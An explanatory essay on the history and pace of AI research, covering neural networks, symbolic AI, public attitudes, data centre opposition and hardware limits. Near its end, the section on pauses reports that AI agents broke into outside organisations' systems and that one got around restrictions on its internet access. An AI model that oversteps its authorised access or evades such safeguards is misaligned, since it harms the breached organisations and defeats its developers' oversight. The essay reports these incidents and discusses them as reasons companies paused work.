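Olazaran follows a school of sociology that treats the winning side's technical superiority as a result of winning, never a cause. His method therefore rules out in advance that neural networks lost partly because they worked badly at the time. But the exclusive-or proof would have been correct whoever won, and nobody in the 1960s could train a deep network well. His explanation is much more convincing for why people concluded from the limits of single-layer networks that all work on neural networks should stop, since no theorem supported that conclusion.

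So the book probably didn't end the research, but it gave people who had left, or had never joined, a respectable reason to stay away. The approach lost its best-known defender when Rosenblatt died in 1971, aged 43.

### How a minority kept neural networks alive

Haigh found that when AI became a normal part of computer science degrees in the 1980s, the textbooks didn't discuss neural networks. Work on them continued under other names and in other departments. Many engineers thought of themselves as working on pattern recognition, which had its own research community. Psychologists and other cognitive scientists used networks to model the brain and didn't need the approval of AI laboratories.

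That community solved the training problem. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on backpropagation in *Nature*. The method replaces each unit's abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a tiny change in any weight changes the output a little. The program can then work backwards from the error, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed and which way to adjust it.

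Paul Werbos had described essentially the same method in a 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people noticed. This is some of the best evidence that the neglect of neural networks delayed progress, because the missing method existed for about 12 years while hardly anyone was looking for it.

Hinton soon left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which backs long-term work in many sciences, supported him there. In 2004 it started a programme led by Hinton that also included Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York. The programme was small compared with DARPA's grants, but it let researchers interested in neural networks, then an unfashionable subject, meet regularly and train students.

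Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, was another refuge. LeCun and Bengio worked there on networks that recognised handwritten digits, using training data from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read postcodes. By 1996 commercial machines were using the technology to read cheques.

Prejudice explains only part of the delay. From about 1990, the bigger problem was probably a lack of data and fast enough computers. Backpropagation was public by 1986. A 1994 profile of AI research at Manchester University listed neural networks among the field's few successes, and Russell and Norvig gave them one of the 27 chapters in their 1995 textbook. Yet neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s.

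### A divided field

The slump of the late 1980s weakened symbolic AI's dominance, and the field split into many approaches. By the early 2010s, researchers who had once met mainly at two general conferences were spread across about a dozen specialised ones.

Rodney Brooks, at MIT, led one of the rebellions. In papers from the early 1990s he accused his colleagues of "puzzlitis", the habit of inventing an obscure logical puzzle and then showing that a new program could solve it. He defined intelligence as whatever abilities a creature needs to survive in the real world. Perception and movement had taken far longer to evolve than logic, so he thought they were the hard part and that researchers should work on them first. His robots constantly sensed their surroundings and reacted to them, whereas Shakey had built an internal model of its world and used it to plan.

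Nobody could settle this dispute with an experiment, because each side could succeed by its own standards without impressing the other. Brooks thought chess and theorem proving were distractions, and his critics didn't see what a robot following a wall had to do with intelligence.

Researchers who followed Brooks's approach also had trouble building on earlier work. Robots were expensive, and a typical one worked in some situations and failed badly in others, so a new student couldn't simply extend the last student's machine. Burfoot thinks the cost also made researchers avoid risky projects. The approach still had one great commercial success in iRobot, which Brooks and his students founded. By the early 2000s, millions of its robotic vacuum cleaners were in use.

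Language researchers disagreed just as deeply but resolved their disagreement. Most AI researchers believed that a computer had to know a lot about the world to make sense of a sentence. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's speech group instead calculated which words were likely to follow one another, and Jelinek joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. The calculations needed an enormous amount of text, which the group found in 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases.

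By about 1992 statistical methods had largely replaced hand-written rules in language processing. Both sides could run their programs on the same recordings and count the mistakes, which helped. Brooks and his critics had no such test. Researchers can disagree about methods for years without much harm if they accept a common test, since the better method will eventually get better scores. Chess provided one, as did the ImageNet competition that AlexNet won in 2012. The test also has to be hard to game, as the planning benchmarks show.

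### Divided effort or early agreement?

Disagreement over methods could have delayed strong AI by dividing researchers among several approaches, so that each advanced slowly. Early agreement could also have delayed it, because everyone would have worked on one approach that might have been wrong.

Whether a field progresses faster by uniting behind one method or splitting between two depends partly on how long it would take to give up on the wrong one. In a simple example, 100 researchers have two methods to choose from. Only one works, and it needs 500 person-years of research, but nobody knows which one it is. If the researchers split evenly, they take 10 years. If they all choose the same method, they take 5 years if it works and D + 5 years if it doesn't, where D is the number of years they need to give up on it. If they are equally likely to choose either method, the united group takes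 5 + D/2 years on average, which is longer than 10 years whenever D is greater than 10.

Unity is therefore better than disagreement only if researchers abandon bad ideas quickly, and in AI they were slow. The *Nature* paper came 17 years after *Perceptrons*, and AlexNet came 43 years after it.

The example leaves out several things. The hundredth researcher on a project usually adds less than the first, which is a reason to divide researchers between approaches. But in 1970 the two approaches didn't look equally promising, because symbolic programs were doing more impressive things. If computers were too slow for useful neural networks anyway, the years spent on symbolic AI delayed progress less than they seem to have. Symbolic research also produced results of its own, including the theorem-proving software that mathematicians now use to check proofs.

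Even so, early agreement looks like the more serious problem in the history of symbolic AI and neural networks. The leading laboratories agreed most in the 1970s and early 1980s, but the approach they shared is not the main source of today's most general systems. The field was most divided in the 1990s and 2000s, when statistical language processing and neural networks both matured. Haigh thinks AI became more interesting in those years. Division also did harm, as Brooks's robots show, but it's hard to find an approach to general intelligence that failed mainly because researchers had too many others to choose from.

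The minority working on neural networks was probably too small to do the work alone. In the example, a group of five would need 100 years. But a small group can keep improving a method until conditions change, and the majority can then adopt it much faster than if it had to start from scratch. This happened after 2012, when most of the field moved to neural networks within a few years.

### Has AI narrowed again?

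Deep learning's position is now at least as strong as symbolic AI's was in the early 1980s. NeurIPS, where much deep learning research appears, has grown much larger than AAAI's general conference.

In a 2023 interview with the journalist Mols, David Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy in San Diego, said that AI research had become too uniform and that the field should "let a thousand AIs bloom". The Computing Community Consortium, a US group that promotes computing research, reports a discussion in which Danks complained of "boundary policing" about what counts as AI. Another speaker said that proposals combining several disciplines had trouble getting money. These are informed opinions, but a count of papers or grants by method would be better evidence.

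AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, offers some support. The panel says that formal reasoning, which guarantees correct conclusions, is much less fashionable than generative AI. Its survey of the AI community found that many people want more of the older methods, and 61.8% of those who answered said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Symbolic techniques currently receive far less than half of research spending.

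The narrowing is less complete than it looks, because researchers increasingly combine neural networks with symbolic programs. For example, AlphaProof, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind, uses a neural network to suggest steps in a mathematical proof and Lean, a symbolic system, to check them. Researchers have also changed how they train neural networks and how long the networks reason before answering. Deep learning can include many different methods, as symbolic AI did, but variety within either approach would help little if the whole approach had a limit.

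### Will scaling be enough?

In the AAAI survey's best-known result, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

The 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% (roughly 260 people) chose reasoning, and only 31% (roughly 150) chose robots and other embodied AI. Respondents were also volunteers, and the small share from companies matters because companies now train nearly all the largest models. People at those companies know more about what scaling can do, but they also have more reason to be optimistic about it.

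The answer shows that most respondents thought something was missing from current approaches, but not how much was missing or how long it would take to find. "Unlikely" could mean a 30% chance or a 3% chance. Somebody who expected AGI within three years, after one more good idea, could sensibly have said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. Many people have read too much into the answer. The title of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* is misleading because the question covered every current approach, not just language models.

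Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought making large language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI. It presented the survey as support for his view and contrasted both with the statement by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. The panel's list of missing capabilities included long-term planning, continual learning, causal reasoning and a lasting memory of particular events.

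Results since then have been better than one would expect if neural networks had been close to their limit in early 2025. The length of tasks that models can complete has kept growing quickly, at least among tasks that METR can score, and GPT-6 Astra has done well on unfamiliar puzzles. Companies have also added new kinds of training, longer reasoning and tools, so LeCun could fairly reply that these systems are not the product of scaling alone. But these additions have been fairly small changes to large neural networks, and they look more like extensions of the dominant approach than a replacement for it.

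Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to one item on the panel's list. Astra did far better when the test set-up preserved its reasoning between requests, which suggests that better memory matters a great deal and that engineers can supply some of it from outside the network. The puzzles don't test whether Astra can keep learning for years as a person does.

If scaling stalls, the sceptics won't have an agreed alternative ready. Many respondents to the AAAI survey want more symbolic reasoning. LeCun wants systems that learn how the physical world works, largely by watching video. The AAAI panel's chapter on embodied AI claims that passively watching video can't teach a machine how to act, so it would need at least a simulated body. These proposals could all be wrong, and at most a few are likely to be important. That is a reason to keep several going with modest funding, as the Canadians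 did for neural networks. LeCun has since left Meta to start a company based on his approach, so at least one alternative has private backing.

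## Have public attitudes slowed the work?

Public attitudes did little measurable harm to AI research before 2026. IBM gave up most of its early AI work around 1960, but complaints about wasted money seem to have influenced that decision at least as much as customers' fears did. The field's two most famous critics did not visibly reduce its funding. By late 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and local opponents had stopped data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Even so, public opposition probably delays strong AI by only weeks or a few months.

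Public attitudes slow research only when they deprive researchers of something they need, such as money, staff or computers. Customers can refuse to buy AI products, voters can press legislators for restrictions, and residents can keep data centres out of their towns. Talented people can choose other careers, and developers can limit their own work. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous but pays for ChatGPT has probably helped the research by contributing money to it.

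### Did fear drive IBM out of AI?

An internal IBM report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI, according to the National Research Council, although some work on checkers and chess continued. IBM had seemed well placed to support AI in the 1950s because it made computers and employed Nathaniel Rochester, an AI enthusiast and the chief designer of its 701 machine. Rochester co-wrote the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop and managed Arthur Samuel's checkers program, Alex Bernstein's chess program and Herbert Gelernter's program for proving theorems in geometry.

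The usual explanation for why IBM suspended its AI research is that thinking machines scared its customers. Rozek (2014) tells the most dramatic version in *As I See It*, a trade newsletter column. In his account, the Dartmouth researchers announced that machines would do any human work within 20 years, orders for the 701 dried up, and IBM suspended the research to calm its customers.

This can't be right as it stands. IBM introduced the 701's successor, the 704, in 1954, so customers had an ordinary reason to stop ordering the older machine before the workshop met. Herbert Simon made the forecast about human work, which Muehlhauser dates to 1960.

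*Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, from the Taiwanese university NCCU, quotes a more careful account by the historian Pamela McCorduck, who describes two separate complaints. IBM's stockholders asked its president, Thomas Watson Jr., why the company was wasting money on playing games. Sales executives worried that customers would find the machines too "psychologically threatening" to buy. IBM responded with a sales campaign that presented the computer as a "quick moron" that could do only what people told it to do.

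So the shareholders complained about waste, and salespeople expected their customers to have the fear. IBM's sales don't suggest that many did. When the company announced its 1401 computer in October 1959, it received more than 5,000 orders in five weeks. The campaign may have already reassured everyone, but then IBM no longer needed to stop the research.

In the talk *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) also recalled that IBM did not take kindly to an engineer "wasting company time playing checkers", so he did much of the work on his own time. He got access to computers largely because his program could run for as long as anyone liked, which made it useful for testing new machines. The test crews let him use the machines from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., and one night he ran learning experiments on four of them.

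John McCarthy, who had a summer job at IBM in 1955, remembered a sharper change there. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he wrote that IBM tolerated AI at first, became intolerant of it in 1959 and stayed that way until about 1983. He thought Rochester's career at IBM had probably suffered because of Rochester's enthusiasm. McCarthy admitted he was writing from memory, and he didn't say why IBM's attitude had changed.

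McCorduck's emphasis on fear also needs some caution. Mirowski (2003), in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, points out that J. C. Shaw, who wrote the Logic Theorist with Simon and Allen Newell, rejected her framing of AI as a threat when she interviewed him. Shaw had seen AI as a way to handle problems too loosely specified for existing computer methods. He spoke only for himself, though, and some people were certainly uneasy. *Will the Computer Outwit Man* (Burck, 1964), a long magazine feature, opened with Frankenstein and the sorcerer's apprentice.

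Fear may therefore have contributed to IBM's decision, but there is better evidence that concern about waste did. The retreat broke up a promising group. Bernstein eventually became a psychiatrist, and Gelernter, whose geometry program McCarthy considered IBM's best AI work of the period, went back to physics. But ARPA started its much larger programme in 1962, so the field soon gained more money than it had lost from IBM.

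During McCarthy's "intolerant" years, IBM still paid for Fred Jelinek's statistical research on speech in the 1970s, which is closer to today's language models than the chess and geometry programs were. IBM seems to have lost interest in work called AI while supporting one of the ideas that later mattered most.

### Dreyfus and Weizenbaum

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, argued in *Alchemy and AI*, written for the RAND Corporation in 1965, that AI's methods could not produce human-level intelligence. He expanded the argument in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He thought AI researchers relied on at least one of four assumptions: that the brain works with something like on/off switches, that the mind follows formal rules, that people can express all knowledge formally, and that the world consists of independent facts.

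Dreyfus's main objection was that people understand situations through habits, bodily experience and background knowledge that they can't fully state. A good chess player notices a promising part of the board before calculating any moves. Researchers might try to write a rule for noticing it, but the program would then need a second rule for when to apply the first, a third for when to apply the second, and so on. Dreyfus compared progress on neat puzzles to climbing a tree to reach the moon. If he was right, a program that solved such puzzles was not a first step towards general intelligence.

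AI researchers reacted angrily to Dreyfus's criticism. He recalled that colleagues working in AI didn't dare be seen having lunch with him. But he doesn't seem to have hurt their funding. The National Research Council records that ARPA increased Stanford's allocation in 1965, the year *Alchemy and AI* appeared, which let the laboratory upgrade its computers and start five major team projects. Graduate enrolments at the leading AI centres also grew rapidly in the first decade of ARPA's support. Funding and recruitment might have grown faster without Dreyfus's criticism, but it didn't stop them from growing.

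Dreyfus did influence some researchers, most famously Terry Winograd, the creator of SHRDLU, who came to accept much of his criticism and turned away from symbolic AI. It isn't obvious that losing such researchers delayed strong AI. Dreyfus mainly attacked symbolic programs, and neural networks later learned a great deal that nobody had managed to write down as rules. If funders had taken him more seriously in 1965, they might have spent more on neural networks.

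Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected to some uses of computers on moral grounds. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a simple program whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. It disturbed him how readily people confided in it, and that psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, argued that computers should not do work that calls for wisdom or compassion, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if they could do it competently.

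A machine that did everything people do would refute much of what Dreyfus said, but it would make Weizenbaum's question more urgent, because society would have to decide which jobs to give it.

Weizenbaum also criticised speech recognition, which he expected to help governments monitor conversations. DARPA ended its speech programme in 1976, the year his book came out, but this looks like a coincidence, because the disputes about the programme were over its results. SIGART grew rapidly between 1973 and 1978, just after Dreyfus's book and around the time of Weizenbaum's, so there is no sign that either man was deterring people.

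The National Research Council says that controversy over AI's social, ethical and philosophical implications affected the field's funding, but the Council's clearest example is about usefulness. Around the time of the Mansfield Amendment, some members of Congress questioned the field's attention to chess and checkers, as IBM's stockholders had before them.

### What people think now

Opinion has become more negative since ChatGPT appeared, although much of the change had happened by 2023. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. In 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. The figure rose to 52% in 2023 and was 50% in June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults. Only 10% of them were more excited than concerned.

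Pollsters have more recently asked about speed and danger. In the September 2026 survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press helps run, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About half thought it was extremely or very important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China. By contrast, Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten want the government to prioritise human control of AI and the protection of workers.

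An October 2026 poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* used a panel that Ipsos recruits from randomly chosen addresses, so its respondents were not simply volunteers. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. Respondents also rated several possible dangers:

| Possible result of AI's growth | Share who saw a high risk |
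| --- | --- |
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People can no longer make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

Extinction, the item most directly about strong AI, came last. Still, a third of respondents considered the risk high, about as many as saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier (34%).

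Respondents were more positive about their own experience, with half saying AI was good for them personally and 49% saying it was bad. This helps explain how AI companies can gain customers while the public becomes more hostile. A person may find a chatbot useful at work and still worry about what millions of them will do to the job market. So far, customers' attitudes have not deprived the leading companies of money.

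Public attitudes might affect recruitment more, because young people are the most negative about AI. In the same poll, 65% of those under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or over. But most people under 30 were never going to become AI researchers, and companies need only a small number of exceptionally able recruits.

Worry about strong AI has also drawn people into building it. OpenAI's founders set it up partly because they feared what a single company might do with AGI, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as their main stated purpose. Both are now among the leading AI companies. Their founders might have worked on AI anyway, but concern about its dangers gave them a reason to start new laboratories and helped them attract staff and donors. That concern may have sped up work on strong AI more than it slowed the work by keeping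 other people away.

### Laws

Legislators have done much less than one might expect from the polls. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Compliance takes staff time, but neither law prohibits companies from training more capable models.

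In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks. This interrupted Italians' use of it, but there is no reason to think it delayed OpenAI's research by nearly as long.

US President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage. The AP-NORC poll found that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, but neither party had a clear lead on the issue, so voters who want slower development may not know whom to vote for. In September 2026 Trump met several technology leaders and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, which leaves the companies to decide how much to restrain themselves.

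Congress has shown more agreement about electricity bills. In July 2026 a House committee voted 52 to 0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). The bill would make large data centres, rather than other customers, pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on data centres, which would affect AI research far more if it became law.

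### Data centres

Local opposition is the clearest case of public attitudes denying AI developers something they want. Town councils can block the enormous data centres that strong AI may need. In February 2026, more than 300 people came to a meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, in a room built for 80. The council voted unanimously to stop a proposed data centre less than two weeks after the public learned of it. The project was small by industry standards, at 27,000 square feet.

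By March, 833 opposition groups were active in 49 states, up from 396 at the end of 2025. More than 300 cities, towns and counties have imposed bans or moratoriums. In July, New York's governor paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium of its kind. Texas followed with a pause in August.

Several organisations have tried to count the projects affected. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, includes delays in its totals. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) gives the figures for the first quarter, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives those for the second. Heatmap Pro, a research service, counts cancellations, and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports its results. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives a lower estimate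 for the third quarter.

| Period in 2026 | US projects affected | What happened to them | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to March | 75, worth about $130 billion | Blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch |
| April to June | 45, worth $68 billion | Blocked or delayed | TechSpot |
| July to September | About $130 billion | Cancelled | Random Lengths News |
| July to September | $64 billion | Halted | McLaren |
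| January to September | At least $260 billion | Cancelled | Random Lengths News |

The two estimates for the third quarter differ by a factor of two, and neither is precise. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned cost, which is one reason Heatmap considers its total an undercount. The total also leaves out some projects stalled by the New York and Texas moratoriums. But developers often propose more sites than they expect to build, so some cancelled projects might never have gone ahead.

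Resistance to data centres has spread beyond the United States. The consultancy STL Partners estimates that opposition has disrupted about $42 billion of investment in Europe, according to The News' *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*. Scotland has frozen planning permission for new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. In one district of Seoul, residents had protested for 172 days by mid-August, and officials said in July that proposed sites would need the consent of most people living within 200 metres.

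Very little of this opposition is explicitly about strong AI. The News lists the main objections as water, power use, electricity prices and land. In Pennsylvania, more than a quarter of over 90 planned projects have been halted or delayed. UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed* describes concerns about bills, polluted water, the landscape, and tax breaks for buildings that create few permanent jobs. One developer there reportedly offered households $10,000 each for their support. That offer makes sense if residents object to local harms, but it would do little to reassure someone who thought the data centre might help cause human extinction.

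General dislike of AI may still make people less willing to put up with those drawbacks. In August 2026, 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, whereas opinion had been roughly evenly split a year earlier. A typical data centre's water and power needs probably didn't change that much in a year, but people may have learned more about them or seen their electricity bills rise. A poll could compare opposition to a data centre with opposition to a factory that has the same effects on power, water and land. The difference would give some idea of how much people object to AI itself.

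### How long a delay?

The effect on strong AI depends on how much computing power the cancellations have removed. The largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. If they would have spent the cancelled $260 billion evenly over four years, the cancellations lowered 2026 spending by $65 billion, to 7.5% below what it would otherwise have been. If spending grows by 75% a year, close to what the biggest companies planned for 2026, it makes up the difference in about seven weeks.

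A more pessimistic calculation, which assumes that the companies would have spent all $260 billion in 2026, puts spending about six months behind. Six months is probably much too high, because large projects take years to build and companies can move some of them to places with less opposition. Most data centres serve both customers and researchers, so a company short of computers could limit its products to protect its most important research.

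Seven weeks is therefore a reasonable rough estimate, although future losses could be larger. About $1 trillion of planned investment faces serious local opposition, and developers have cancelled about half of the projects that met a backlash in 2026. If they also cancelled half of this planned investment, the delay would be about three months by the first calculation. Statewide bans could lengthen the delay, especially if they spread to the places with the most spare electricity.

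### Calls to slow down and actual pauses

The most famous call for a pause caused no visible delay. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its intended rival to GPT-4. In July, Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI.

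OpenAI's Sam Altman said in April 2023 that his company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. This was not necessarily because of the letter, which he criticised for lacking technical detail. OpenAI had only just released GPT-4, so it had other reasons to wait.

In October 2025, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. No government imposed such a ban, and investment continued to grow.

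More calls came in *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 and in an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that September. Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators may catch dangerous behaviour, but their presence alone doesn't slow development.

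The companies paused some work in 2026, mostly in response to accidents. In July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August it announced that, for two weeks, it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. If that hold began after OpenAI discovered the break-in on 20 July, it lasted less than six weeks.

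Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI then stopped a much wider range of work on its most capable models after one of its agents got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. It gave no end date and said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

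The August pauses probably delayed the affected projects by two to six weeks. The field lost less time, because other laboratories continued and the companies could do other research in the meantime. The September pause could matter more because it was broader and open-ended. Delaying a public release matters less, since a company can keep learning from a model it hasn't released.

The companies had evidence that their systems were doing things the companies had not authorised, which was a good reason to pause even if the public knew nothing about it. They may also have worried about their reputations, but it would be misleading to blame these pauses on public hostility.

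### Obstruction or safeguard?

People who regard resistance as obstruction argue that strong AI could bring large benefits, such as better medicine, and that every month of delay does harm by postponing them. A town that rejects a data centre avoids the noise and the higher bills, but almost all the people harmed by the delay live elsewhere. Restrictions in one country may also shift the work to another without making it any safer. Trump's argument about China is a version of this objection.

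People who see resistance as a safeguard reply that some mistakes would be irreversible. Companies have strong financial reasons to continue, and the break-ins of 2026 showed that even the developers could not always control their agents. Delay can give researchers time to improve safeguards and legislators time to understand what they are regulating. Residents also have a legitimate interest in their water and electricity, whatever strong AI might do for the rest of the world.

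A simple calculation suggests that the two sides need to disagree about how a delay would change the risk of catastrophe. Suppose strong AI would bring equal benefits every month for 50 years, and a catastrophe at the start would destroy all of them. A one-month delay loses one six-hundredth of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.17 percentage points. That is a small reduction, and the threshold would be even lower if the calculation included the people a catastrophe might kill. But the delay could increase the risk if a less careful competitor uses the month to take the lead.

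The value of a delay therefore depends largely on what people do with the extra time. OpenAI and Anthropic could use their pauses to fix the problems that had caused them, which makes a few lost weeks easy to justify. Cancelling a data centre over water use doesn't produce a new safety technique, and the developer may build it somewhere else. Residents may have good reasons to reject a data centre, but protection from strong AI is usually not among them.

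## Was the larger obstacle computing power or a missing idea?

For neural networks, the approach behind today's most general systems, slow computers were probably the larger obstacle until the late 1990s. Even many more researchers couldn't have trained a modern network on the machines of 1986. But by 1998 the fastest supercomputers could in principle have done work that nobody did until 2012, so slow computers explain less of the delay after that. It is harder to say whether an important idea is still missing. By 2026 neural networks had come much further than many sceptics expected, but they still needed far more examples to learn from than people do.

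Researchers have argued about this since the field began. In the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, John McCarthy and his co-organisers conceded that computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they thought "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but that nobody could yet write programs that took full advantage of existing machines. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018), who quotes the proposal in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, notes that no computer at the time had more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory.

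### Moravec's estimate

The best-known argument that slow computers held back AI is Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. He estimated that the retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That makes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he concluded that matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS.

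Moravec's extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain is shaky. He scaled by volume, but by his own figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would give 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate. Neither method is obviously right, because much of the brain's volume is wiring, and nobody knows how much of the wiring's function a program would have to imitate.

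Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a computer with about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the agreement does little to confirm his estimate.

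Moravec's forecast for hardware was good. He expected 100 million MIPS to reach home computers before 2030, and by the early 2020s the fastest graphics cards for gamers did nearly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, which is roughly the same speed. A computer with one of these cards still can't do every human job, because it also needs the right program. Moravec expected developers to train programs on much bigger computers and then copy the results to small ones, which is how AI companies now work.

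### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec's historical argument doesn't depend on the brain estimate. He says general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. In the 1970s most AI laboratories used PDP-10 computers, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many bought a VAX, which cost about $100,000 and provided 1 MIPS. A few years later, a Sun-3 workstation provided about the same for $10,000.

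AI hardware was slow partly because, as computers got much cheaper, laboratories bought more of them instead of faster ones. Moravec blames tight budgets and, in the 1980s, a growing number of research groups that had to share the money. He also blames habit, saying that researchers enjoyed having a computer to themselves and that some still felt the early machines should have been powerful enough.

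After 1990, the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs that read text and recognised speech improved in the same years. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP solved an algebra problem that had stumped mathematicians for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so a 1-MIPS machine would have needed nearly five years.

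The timing fits Moravec's explanation, although researchers also adopted statistical methods and got more data in the 1990s. Chess is better evidence. Its prestige attracted computer companies, which lent chess programmers their best machines, and chess programs improved steadily while the rest of AI worked with 1 MIPS. However, a chess program gains more directly from extra speed than most programs do, because it can look further ahead.

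In 2012, Ben Goertzel also ranked weak hardware first among the reasons AGI hadn't arrived, followed by low funding and the difficulty of integrating components. A mind may need many parts that work closely together, in which case a system with most of them could still show little intelligence. Goertzel's ranking is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that a small, well-funded team could probably achieve AGI within ten years. If hardware was the main problem, a well-funded team would have faced it too, unless he expected computers to improve enough during the decade.

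In 2023, Voss and Jovanović wrote that hardware "may not be a major bottleneck at this time", because ChatGPT had shown that computers could run a sophisticated language program. Their remark doesn't conflict with Moravec's account, which is about the 1970s. It also concerns running a model, which takes far less computing power than training one. Companies that trained large models evidently didn't think they had enough computing power, since they kept buying as many chips as they could.

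### Could anyone have trained AlexNet in 1986?

AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, offers a way to test the hardware explanation, because its developers trained it with backpropagation, which was public by 1986. AlexNet does about 1.45 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. Learning from a picture takes about three times as many, or 4.35 billion, because the program also has to work backwards through the network to adjust the weights. The developers went through the 1.2 million training pictures about 90 times, so the total was:

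1.2 million × 90 × 4.35 billion ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

Dividing this by a computer's speed gives the training time. The speeds for the older machines come from Moravec, with each of his instructions or calculations counted as one arithmetic operation.

| Computer | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sun-3 workstation, mid-1980s | 1 million | 15,000 years |
| Supercomputer, 1990 | 1 billion | 15 years |
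| Computer for an AI program, 1998 | 500 million | 30 years |
| Fastest supercomputers, 1998 | 1 trillion | 5.4 days |
| Two gaming graphics cards, 2012 | about 1 trillion | 5 to 6 days (actual time) |

If anything, 15,000 years is too short, because a Sun-3 needed many instructions to multiply two numbers with decimal places. AlexNet also wouldn't have fitted in its memory, since the network's roughly 60 million parameters take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each, and a Sun-3 typically had only a few. A hundred times as many researchers wouldn't have changed this, though they might have found a smaller network that did something useful.

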